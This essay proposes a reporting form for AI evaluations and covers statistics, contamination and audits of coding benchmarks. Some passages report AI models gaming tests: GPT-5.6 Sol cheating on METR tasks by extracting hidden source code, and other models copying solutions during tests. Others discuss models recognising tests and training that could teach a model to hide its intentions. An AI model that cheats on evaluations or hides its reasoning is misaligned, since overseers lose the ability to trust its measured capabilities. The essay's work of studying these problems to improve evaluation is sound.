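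Each result needs its own label, since one table can include results from several testers. The label is also separate from the score. *AgentStripes* (2026), a system for rating AI agents, rates each capability from 0 to 3 and separately records how strong the evidence is. If a developer describes a strong safety mechanism but there is no other evidence for it, the mechanism gets a 3 with one of the lowest evidence levels. The level depends on where the evidence came from, so the judges do not choose it. Likewise, a developer should not be able to choose a more flattering label for its own test.

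"Reported by the developer" does not imply poor quality, because a developer may have months to test a model that outsiders see for only a few days, and it knows details of the training that they do not. Some participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted developers to produce at least a basic model of the risks, which outside evaluators would check, challenge or extend. Readers would then need to see what each side contributed and where the two sides disagree.

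### One form or several

Capability tests measure what a model can do, and safeguard tests measure how well its protections withstand attack. Studies with human participants typically compare people who use the model with people who do not, for example to find out whether it helps beginners with laboratory work.

The SEC faced a similar choice in 2008, when it proposed special treatment for structured finance ratings, according to a release on govinfo. It eventually chose a single form for all ratings, with some items that apply only to asset-backed securities.

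A single form is easier to learn and search than a separate form for each type of evaluation. It also prevents evaluators from choosing the form with the least awkward questions. They could otherwise do this often, because many evaluations don't fit neatly into one type. For example, when security experts use a model to help them break into a browser, they are testing the model's capability, but the result also depends on the experts and on any active safeguards.

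The main argument for separate forms is that the same term can mean different things in different evaluations. "Effort" in a capability test means trying to get the model's best performance, but in a safeguard test it means trying to defeat the model's protections. "Contamination" in a safeguard test can mean that the developer may have trained the model to refuse the exact attacks in a published test while leaving it open to slightly different ones. A form worded broadly enough to cover all these cases would lead to vague answers. STREAM can be so detailed partly because its subject is narrow.

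Studies with human participants differ most from the others. Suppose 10 of 20 people succeed at a task with a model's help and 7 of 20 succeed without it. The difference is 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 15 points worse with the model to 45 points better. Adding questions would not solve this, because there would still be only 40 people. A reader also needs to know whether the groups were similar at the start and what help the comparison group had. If that group could use a search engine, the study measures what the model adds to a search engine.

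The best solution is a common form with a short supplement for each type of evaluation:

| Type | Information in the supplement |
|---|---|
| Capability test | Attempts allowed per task, conditions for any human comparison, and a sample task |
| Safeguard test | The attackers' skill, time and knowledge of the system, what counted as a successful attack, and whether the developer fixed weaknesses during the test |
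| Study with human participants | Number and background of participants, how researchers assigned them to groups, what tools each group had, and how many dropped out |

An evaluation that combines two types would need both supplements. Using supplements keeps the information every reader needs in the same place, and a benchmark team that had no participants doesn't have to answer questions about them.

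Even without the supplements, 19 items may be too many for a first attempt. An evaluator could begin with the result (item 1), the benchmark and harness versions (item 2), the quality of information (item 9), conflicts of interest (item 10), the model version (item 16), elicitation (item 17) and safeguards (item 18). Item 2 alone would have shown readers that OpenAI's launch table compared scores from different harnesses.

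## Stating the test procedure and the uncertainty of the result

An evaluator should begin the form before running the test, because some entries, such as the score that would count as dangerous, deserve less trust if the evaluator wrote them after seeing the result. The entries below follow the order of the work, so their item numbers are out of sequence. Most of the adequate entries adapt examples that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for STREAM, their reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. The examples concern an invented model, Apex 2.7, and invented tests of laboratory skill.

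### The claim, the model and its safeguards

| Entry | Weak | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and contrary result (item 3) | "This test measures biological risk." | The test measures whether the model can solve laboratory problems like an expert, which could help a novice make a pathogen. A score below 60%, the average for science students, is strong evidence that it cannot. A higher score is weak evidence that it can. The evaluator sent these thresholds to an outside body before the test. |
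| Model version and settings (items 2 and 16) | "Apex 2.7" | Apex 2.7-post, snapshot of 15 December 2024, identical to the public release; temperature 1.0, high reasoning effort, hosted by the developer |
| Safeguards (item 18) | "Tested with guardrails" | Refusal training, a content filter and the removal of dangerous knowledge were all active. Testers spent 240 hours on general ways round them, and 12 more on this test because the model refused many questions. It still refused 3 of 48. |

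A score below the 60% threshold, which is worse than science students do, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill, because multiple-choice questions about laboratory work are easier than the work itself. Passing the threshold is weaker evidence of skill, since the model may still be unable to guide a real experiment.

Evaluators should state when they set a threshold, because an evaluator who has already seen a score of 58% can easily find reasons to put the threshold at 60%. When a conclusion rests on several tests, the evaluator should also state which combination of results would have changed it. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' examples, the developer would have assigned a higher risk level if the model had met three of five conditions. The five conditions included beating the average expert on at least two benchmarks and raising novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage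 points. Anyone with the results can check whether the developer followed such a rule.

The version entry should name the company that hosted the model, because hosting can change what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that some hosts accept only shorter inputs or store the model's numbers less precisely to save money. It recommends a small trial run to check that the results roughly match published ones. If the evaluator tested an earlier version than the one on sale, McCaslin and colleagues also want an estimate of how much the two differ in ability.

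A model can score lower without its safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model report in which the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests. Training the other version to stop refusing may have damaged its other abilities. Neither version's score is a reliable upper limit on what the model can do, which is another reason to report both.

### Prompts, scoring and graders

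| Entry | Weak | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools, attempts and compute (item 17) | "We used optimised prompts and tools." | Sample prompt attached; access to three scientific databases; five answers per question, of which only the best counts; at most 16,384 tokens (word fragments) and 120 seconds per answer; six researchers worked on elicitation for eight weeks |
| Scoring rule (item 2) | "Accuracy" | One point for each correct step in a laboratory protocol and none for a step with an error; questions with more steps count for more |
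| Graders (item 2) | "Experts graded the answers." | Five microbiologists with doctorates; three graded each answer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it; Krippendorff's alpha 0.81; they disagreed on 23% of questions and dropped 7% of answers after discussion |

The number of attempts is of little use to readers without the rule for combining the results, because different rules can give very different scores that could all be reported as "accuracy". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and the evaluator allows five independent attempts. The expected score is 30% if the evaluator averages over attempts, 83% if one success counts as solving the task, and 16% if at least three are needed.

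Counting only the best of five answers makes sense if an attacker could try them all and see which works, but it overstates the model's usefulness to someone who cannot recognise the right answer.

An evaluator who adjusts prompts until the score on a set of questions rises has partly fitted the prompts to those questions. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. With 100 questions, the suggested split leaves only 20 to 30 for the published result, so the entry should give the size of each set.

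Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between graders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. When a model does the grading, the evaluator should compare its grades with those of people. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, three experts regraded 192 of the 1,920 answers, chosen at random, and their grades had a correlation of about 0.8 with the model's.

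A correlation shows whether two graders rank answers in a similar order, but not whether one is more generous. If a model gives every answer one point more than the experts do, the correlation is perfect even though every score is too high. The entry should therefore also give the average difference between the grades. ISED points out that model graders can make systematic errors, and McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that these graders favour answers from models of their own family.

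### The human comparison and the number of runs

| Entry | Weak | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline (item 1) | "The model approaches expert level." | Fifteen experts with doctorates averaged 62% (95% confidence interval 51.7% to 72.3%). They had eight hours and internet access but no AI, and earned $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores. |
| Number of runs (item 11) | "47.3%" | Average of 47.3% over ten complete runs (95% confidence interval 42.1% to 52.5%); best run 68.8% |

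The term "expert" is broad. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, microbiologists averaged 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens but 58.3% on questions about delivering them. The time and pay experts receive also matter, because rushed or bored experts score lower, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

If there is no human comparison, a panel of specialists could agree in advance which scores would worry them. Comparing a model with earlier ones is easier, but each new model may look only slightly more capable than the last, even as the gains add up to a dangerous level.

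The number of runs matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, and its square is the variance. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Compared with one run, two runs reduce the variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Ten runs of 100 questions are therefore less informative than one run of 1,000 different questions.

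Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the answers less random, because this changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the variance.

The confidence interval in the table appears to leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. McCaslin and colleagues give a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If this is the spread between the ten runs, dividing it by the square root of ten and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.1 points, almost the same as the 5.2 in their example. In that case, the interval describes the model's performance on these particular questions and would be too narrow for a claim about similar ones.

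NIST's *New Report*, which summarises guidance from February 2026, calls performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". In NIST's tests, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Either measure can be right, depending on the purpose, so the entry should name the one it uses.

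NIST also shows why the number of runs should suit the test. A group of models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and questions about logical fallacies. Their results on each table question varied less from run to run, so extra runs would help less there than on the fallacy questions. It would be better to add new table questions.

### The interval for 83 out of 100

ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If the test were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true success rate, which is the share the model would get right on an endless supply of similar questions.

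The Wilson method reproduces ISED's figures. If the true rate is p, scores on random sets of n questions vary around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. The Wilson interval contains every value of p that would put the observed score within that distance:

|0.83 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/100)

Squaring both sides and collecting the terms gives a quadratic equation for the two ends of the interval:

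1.0384p² − 1.6984p + 0.6889 = 0

The solutions are 74.5% and 89.1%. For any observed score s, with z = 1.96, the general formula is:

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

As a check, if the true rate were 74.5%, the lower end of the interval, the standard error would be 4.4 points. A score of 83% would then be 1.96 standard errors above the true rate, at the limit of what chance would plausibly produce. At the upper end, 89.1%, the standard error is only 3.1 points, so the interval extends further below 83% than above it.

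A simpler method calculates the standard error from the observed score, then adds and subtracts 1.96 times that amount, which gives 75.6% to 90.4%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested this method on simulated results with a known true rate. With 100 questions, its "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the simple interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson method or a simple Bayesian one for small tests.

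Setting most questions aside for tuning makes the result less certain. If only 25 of the 100 questions remain for testing and the model answers 21 correctly, the Wilson interval runs from about 65% to 94%.

### Comparing 83 with 87

The Wilson interval for a second model that scores 87 out of 100 is 79.0% to 92.2%. ISED notes that because the two intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better.

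An evaluator should calculate the interval for the difference between two scores directly, because whether the scores' own intervals overlap is only a rough guide. With 830 and 870 correct answers out of 1,000, the intervals are 80.5% to 85.2% and 84.8% to 88.9%, which overlap slightly. But the interval for the difference runs from 0.9 to 7.1 points, so the second model probably is better. With the same percentages on 100 questions, the standard errors of the two scores are 3.8 and 3.4 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 5.0 points. The difference is therefore 4 points, give or take 9.9, and could easily be zero.

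This calculation treats the two tests as separate. If both models answered the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, so the paired comparison removes much of the variation caused by question difficulty.

Even a paired comparison cannot establish here that the model scoring 87 is better than the one scoring 83. The evidence for the second model is strongest if it correctly answered all 83 questions that the first model got right, plus four more. Even then, if the models were equally good, all four differences would favour the same model 12.5% of the time. Miller's paired formula gives an interval of 0.1 to 7.9 points in this case, which just excludes zero, but the formula relies on the large-sample approximation that Bowyer and colleagues warn against. Readers can do the exact calculation if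 the evaluator reports how many questions each model alone got right.

### When questions are not independent

All of these intervals are calculated as if the answers were independent of one another. They are not independent when several questions concern the same text, are translations of the same problem or use the same piece of software. For example, a model that misunderstands a text may get every question about it wrong.

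Suppose the 100 questions consist of five about each of 20 texts. If the model always gets all five right or all five wrong, the test contains only 20 independent results. A more realistic correlation within each text might be 0.5. A standard approximation divides the number of questions by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, which is 3, so the 100 questions give about as much information as 33 independent ones. The Wilson interval for a score of 83% then widens from 74–89% to about 67–92%.

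Clustered standard errors make this correction from the data. In the formula Miller uses, each answer scores 1 or 0, and the evaluator subtracts the average score from it to get its deviation:

clustered standard error = √(ordinary standard error² + S/n²)

To get S, the evaluator multiplies the two deviations for each pair of different questions in the same group, adds the products and doubles the total. If the answers in a group tend to be right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the answers are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

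The correction can be large. Miller applied it to results from Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 texts, and the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which contains the same school mathematics problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On another reading test, RACE-H, it hardly changed.

Repeated trials can have the same problem. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested how models reason in games, using many trials with the same prompt, game and history. It calculated confidence intervals by drawing whole groups of trials at random, with replacement, 2,000 times. For individual models, these intervals were a median of 4.1 times wider than those from the Wilson formula.

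Small tests need extra care because Bowyer and colleagues found that even clustered intervals were unreliable for them. The entry should give the number of groups next to the number of questions, so that readers do not mistake 100 questions on 20 texts for 100 separate pieces of evidence.

### Errors the interval leaves out

A confidence interval covers sampling error, which comes from chance in the choice of questions or in the model's answers. It does not cover the error that arises when a test measures the wrong thing. Adding questions reduces sampling error and narrows the interval, but the result stays wrong if the new questions have the same fault as the existing ones.

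Suppose that 300 of a test's 1,000 questions concern laboratory techniques an attacker would not need. The model scores 95% on those and 60% on the other 700, so its overall score is 70.5%, with an interval of roughly 68% to 73%. The 60% score is the relevant one for the risk, and it is far outside that interval. Faulty questions and lenient graders also cause errors that the interval does not account for. If a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and the grader also accepts three wrong ones, the published score is 83%, and the mistake cannot be detected from that score alone.

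An evaluator should describe known biases separately from the uncertainty interval and give their direction and, where possible, their size. "The grader was too lenient on 3 of the 100 answers we checked" is more useful than a general warning that automated grading has limitations.

### The assumptions that matter most

The five most influential assumptions in an AI evaluation (item 13) include choices about method as well as beliefs about the world. METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much one choice of method can matter.

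METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave Sol over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a full day.

Sol often cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

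| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it avoided. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is partly why that interval is so wide.

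The standard method's interval of 5 to 40 hours contains neither of the other estimates. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" could not have known that a different scoring choice could raise the estimate more than twentyfold. METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models.

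An entry for this evaluation under item 13 could read:

1. Cheating counts as failure. Leaving the attempts out raises the estimate from 11.3 to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raises it to over 270.
2. The evaluator detected the cheating. Any successful cheating it missed makes the 11.3-hour estimate too high, by an unknown amount.
3. The prompts and task instructions did not cause the cheating. Different wording could change how often the model cheats, but the size of the effect is unknown.
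4. The tasks are long enough to measure this model. An estimate of 270 hours is far beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable results.
5. The other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, are accurate. An error in them would not change the time horizon but would weaken the conclusion about Sol's abilities.

Some of these effects have no numerical estimate. For those, "unknown" is a better entry than a guess, because it shows readers where evidence is missing. The first assumption should also appear next to the headline result.

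To measure the effect of an assumption, an evaluator should change one thing at a time. An example from McCaslin and colleagues follows this only in part. Apex 2.7 scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with additional software around the model. It scores 63.7% when the evaluator also raises the limits on time and length and counts the best of five answers. The last 11.1 points could come from the higher limits, the extra attempts or both. If two choices depend on each other, the evaluator should report their effects separately and together.

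### Signs that the model recognised the test

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test (item 20) evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Needham and colleagues and by Abdelnabi and Salem, as evidence that models have this ability. It replicates the finding on 37 openly downloadable models.

The paper warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the evaluator measured. A model may detect a test without behaving differently. It may also react only to the format, for example by labelling any multiple-choice question a test. This matters little in a chemistry quiz but could matter a great deal in a test of whether the model obeys its instructions.

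Tests also differ in how easily models recognise them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that measures both how well a model recognises tests and how recognisable a benchmark is. The tool includes transcripts of tests from current model reports and transcripts of ordinary use. With it, an evaluator could report how recognisable a benchmark is even if the model never mentions being tested.

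Most evaluators will start with what the model writes. The International Network recommends reporting any mention of a test alongside the results and discussing how it might affect them. It adds that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A weak entry would therefore be "We saw no signs of evaluation awareness", because readers cannot tell whether anyone looked. An adequate entry for an invented safety test might read:

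> An automated scanner searched the model's reasoning in all 500 transcripts, and two people checked 50 of its labels. The model mentioned in 100 transcripts that it might be in a test. It broke the rules in 2 of those (2%) and in 32 of the other 400 (8%). We did not measure how often the model recognised a test without mentioning it.

The overall rate of rule-breaking here is 6.8%, which does not show the difference between the two groups. That difference does not prove that recognition improved the model's behaviour, because the scenarios that looked most like tests may also have offered less temptation to break the rules. To check this, the evaluator could remove the cues that made the scenarios recognisable as tests, run the same scenarios again and report both rates.

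The entry should also state whether the evaluator could read the model's full reasoning and whether the developer had rewarded or penalised the model for what that reasoning contained. METR could read Sol's raw reasoning and observed that the model reasoned about the test environment. It praised OpenAI for not training against the content of the reasoning, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. If a developer trains a model this way, the model may mention testing less often only because it has stopped writing such thoughts down.

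## Stating where the data came from and how good the information is

An evaluator can report every setting correctly and still mislead readers if the test items are faulty or the model saw them in training. Four entries in the adapted form cover these problems: reliability (item 5), types of data (item 8), information quality (item 9) and contamination (item 19). Two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, are good examples because OpenAI recommended and audited both, then withdrew its support.

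The two benchmarks work in the same way. Most tasks start from an issue, a fault report or request that someone posted about software on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before programmers dealt with it, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The evaluator then runs tests that the model has not seen, and the patch must pass all of them. Some check that the patch solves the problem, and others check that it has not broken anything else.

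### Describing the test items

A description of test data should answer the questions below. The answers for SWE-bench Verified come from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) and from Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025).

| Question | SWE-bench Verified | Why readers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the items? | Contributors to 12 open-source Python projects | They wrote tests for one particular fix, and these may reject other correct fixes. |
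| When? | Half the issues date from 2020 or earlier; researchers collected them in 2023 | Newer models have probably seen the issues and the fixes. |
| How did anyone validate them? | Three developers screened each task | Screening finds only the faults it looks for. |
| Are they public? | Yes, all 500, with their solutions | Evaluators have no unseen items for comparison. |
| Which languages and domains? | Python only; nearly half the tasks concern Django, a tool for building websites | The score may not apply to other software. |
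| How hard are they? | Developers estimated that about 90% take less than an hour | A high score says little about long projects. |

The overall score depends on the mix of projects, so the evaluator should also publish a score for each project. A company that doesn't use Django can then look at the results for the other projects.

Evaluators don't always run every item. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, GPT-5 was tested on 477 of the 500 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its systems. Its entry is a good example because it gives the reason for the omission and its likely effect. On the public leaderboard, GPT-5 Mini would score 59.8% without those tasks and 59.9% with them.

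The entry on validation should name the faults that the checkers looked for. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, SWE-bench. They rated two faults from 0 to 3: an issue too vague to solve, and tests that reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of its three reviewers gave either fault a 2 or 3, or flagged another major problem. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. No rating covered tests that accept wrong solutions, which reviewers could only mention in a free-text field. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot software, rejects such one-sided checks and measures both kinds of error.

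### Checking for contamination

When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later test for this, in which the company used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per task, changing its approach between turns. For some tasks, all three reproduced details of the fix or the task description word for word. Google's model did so when given only the task's ID.

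GPT-5 had access to the answers, so it could have leaked them in its questions. OpenAI used another model to check for such leaks, and staff read the published examples. The examples show that the models had seen some tasks, but OpenAI did not say how many tasks each model could reproduce, so readers can't estimate how much this prior exposure raised the scores.

OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had information about the parameter from a later version of Django. An experienced Django programmer might have known about it too, so this is evidence that the model used outside knowledge, but not necessarily that it had memorised the benchmark. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 only because of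 such knowledge, that knowledge would account for 6.2 points of its score.

Each kind of check misses something:

| Check | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to recite items or answers | Items it memorised | Items that helped it but that it cannot recite, or the effect on the score |
| Look for details that the task does not contain | Use of outside knowledge | Whether the knowledge came from the benchmark, or a memorised answer that looks like ordinary reasoning |
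| Compare scores on public and held-back items | A higher score on the public items | The cause, if the two sets differ in difficulty |
| Compare scores on items from before and after the training data ends | A higher score on the older items | The cause, if the newer items are harder or easier |
| Search the training data for items or "canary" strings | Exact copies | Paraphrases, translations and copies without the string |
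| Read the logs of the test | Answers the model looked up during the test | Anything it learned in training |

The two score comparisons are hard to interpret. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises a study by Liang and colleagues in which models fixed most of the benchmark's issues but did worse on issues from elsewhere. Memorisation could explain this, but the issues from elsewhere could also have been harder. Brand and Denain mention the opposite result on a related benchmark, where a model did better on issues from after its training data ended. They add that the sample was small and that the newer issues may have been easier.

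ISED recommends keeping some items out of every public release as a control, preferably held by an impartial third party. The held-back set has to be large. If a model scores 80% on 450 public items and 70% on 50 held-back ones, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of 13 points, so it could easily be chance. With 250 items in each set, the margin falls to about 7.5 points, and the same gap would be good evidence of a real difference.

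A model can also find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. To prevent this on SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes all changes made after the issue. An entry under item 19 should cover access to answers both in training and during the test.

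### Why 59.4% is not the benchmark's error rate

For its audit, OpenAI chose the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, which is 82:

- 49 had tests that insisted on details of one particular solution. In one case, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, but the issue never mentioned that name.
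- 26 had tests for things the issue did not ask for. One original fix had dealt with three issues, but the model was told about only one of them.
- 7 had other faults.

Models tend to fail problems with unfair tests, so these problems make up a much larger share of a sample of failures than of the whole benchmark. If the reviewers were right about all 82, at least 16.4% of the 500 problems are faulty. The audit gives no upper limit because it did not cover the other 362. Unfair tests are probably much rarer among those, since o3 passed them consistently, although it may have passed some from memory.

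*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of tests for software repairs. It gives no combined error rate because each published rate depends on how the researchers chose their sample.

An earlier review found a lower share of faulty problems than OpenAI's did, probably because the two teams applied different standards. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5–10% of the whole benchmark was faulty. If the 40 were a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of invalid problems is 22% to 50%, below OpenAI's 59.4%. OpenAI's sample also contained problems that o3 sometimes solved, so it should have had a lower share of faults.

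Even the minimum of 16.4% makes the top scores hard to interpret. A model that failed all 82 faulty problems could score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left almost no room to measure further progress.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI had checked the benchmark for contamination and found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But OpenAI did not report auditing the tests.

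The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Anthropic's model Claude. Many tests barely checked the feature the model was supposed to build. In one task, the original programmers had made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the tests required the same mistake, so a correct solution would have failed.

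OpenAI retracted its recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter screened all 731 tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

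Unlike the 59.4%, this estimate covers the whole public set. However, nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in the same depth, so it leaves out any faults the filter missed. Reviewing a random sample of those tasks would have shown roughly how many it missed. If engineers had checked 50 and found 5 broken, the estimate based on their review would have risen from 34% to about 40%.

Readers can't correct a score by subtracting the broken tasks, because some faults lower scores and others raise them. The best model passed 587 tasks, or 80.3%. By the engineers' count, 249 tasks were broken and 482 were not. The model could have solved anywhere from 338 of those 482 (70%), if it passed every broken task, to all of them, if it passed only 105 broken ones. OpenAI could remove this uncertainty by publishing each model's score on the tasks its reviewers did not reject.

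SWE-bench Verified also has tests that accept wrong patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote tests to cover code that the original tests did not reach and to catch plausible but wrong patches that they had created on purpose. The new tests rejected about one in five patches that had passed before. The leading system fell to fifth place as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. A similar exercise, *UTBoost* (2025), found 169 wrongly accepted patches and changed 11 of 45 leaderboard positions.

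The size of this problem is uncertain too. *What's in a Benchmark?* cites a study of three systems in which only 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. Wu and colleagues warn that extra tests can reject valid solutions, so part of the fall to 62.2% may come from overly strict tests.

### Writing the information-quality statement

Much of this was public well before OpenAI's audit. By the middle of 2025, anyone reporting a SWE-bench Verified score could have said that the tasks and solutions were public, that the benchmark's makers expected contamination, that outsiders put the error rate at 5–10%, and that the screening had not rated whether tests would accept wrong patches. In February 2026, OpenAI should have added one sentence next to the 59.4% figure: "These 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the benchmark; we did not audit the 362 problems that our model solved consistently."

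A complete statement, adapted from items 5, 8 and 9 of the credit rating form, answers six questions:

1. Which data were essential? Data are essential if the conclusion could change without them. For a coding test, they include the tasks, the hidden tests, the model's patches and the facts about its training.
2. Which of these were unavailable? The evaluator should name what it asked for and did not get, such as a search of the training data.
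3. What did the evaluator verify, and how? The statement needs the number of items, how the evaluator chose them, and what share was wrong in each direction.
4. What did it take on trust from the developer? Each such claim should appear as the developer's claim, not as a finding.
5. How does the information compare with that behind similar evaluations? The evaluator should name those evaluations and compare each kind of weakness separately.
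6. Is the information good enough for the conclusion? The answer can be no.

The fifth question would have been useful in February 2026. OpenAI could still have written that SWE-Bench Pro showed less contamination than the benchmark it replaced, SWE-bench Verified, but it would also have had to tell readers that it had not audited the new benchmark's tests.

### A grade or free text

A grade is quick to read and makes results easy to sort, but it can hide the reasons behind it. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", while the text on the same page still gives the old error estimate of 5–10%. Readers may dismiss the benchmark entirely if they see only the label, or trust it too much if they see only the estimate.

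GRADE, the best-known scheme, comes from medicine. It rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and raters must give their reasons for lowering a rating, such as imprecise results or a risk of bias.

*Development of a Quality Assessment Framework for the AI Act's Article 53(1)(d)* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a much more detailed scheme for grading the training data summaries that the European Union requires from developers of general-purpose AI models. Raters answer 242 weighted questions, and the totals become two grades from A+ to F, one for transparency and one for usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues chose the weights by judgement. Raters assume that an entry is correct unless something in the summary contradicts it, so a clear and consistent summary could get a high grade even if it is false.

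Selecting tasks by numerical score requires a cut-off, which is another judgement. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) describes an audit in which a language model scored the quality of each task's tests from 0 to 100. With a cut-off of 80, the audit kept 461 of the 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks (63%). A different cut-off would have changed that figure, so it means little without the criteria used to produce it.

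How well raters agree depends on what they have to judge. Two of Reuel and colleagues' reviewers agreed closely when they sorted 730 recommendations from research papers into categories, with a Cohen's kappa (which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.865 to 0.895 for categories that allowed only one answer. But sorting recommendations is easier than judging quality. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the two reviews' counts of broken tasks differed by 49, and their judgements about the type of fault overlapped in 74% of cases.

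Experts can disagree even on a yes-or-no question. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a study in which four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed patches without knowing who wrote them, including 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those 47. Although the maintainers lacked some of their usual automated checks, the result still suggests that a single expert's verdict is an unreliable basis for a grade.

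The rule for combining reviewers' verdicts also matters. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI followed the strictest of three reviewers. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of sound tasks by mistake, this rule discards 27% of them, while a majority vote discards 3%. A strict rule makes sense for building a benchmark, because losing good tasks does little harm, but it could give poor grades to a lot of good work if used to grade an evaluator's information.

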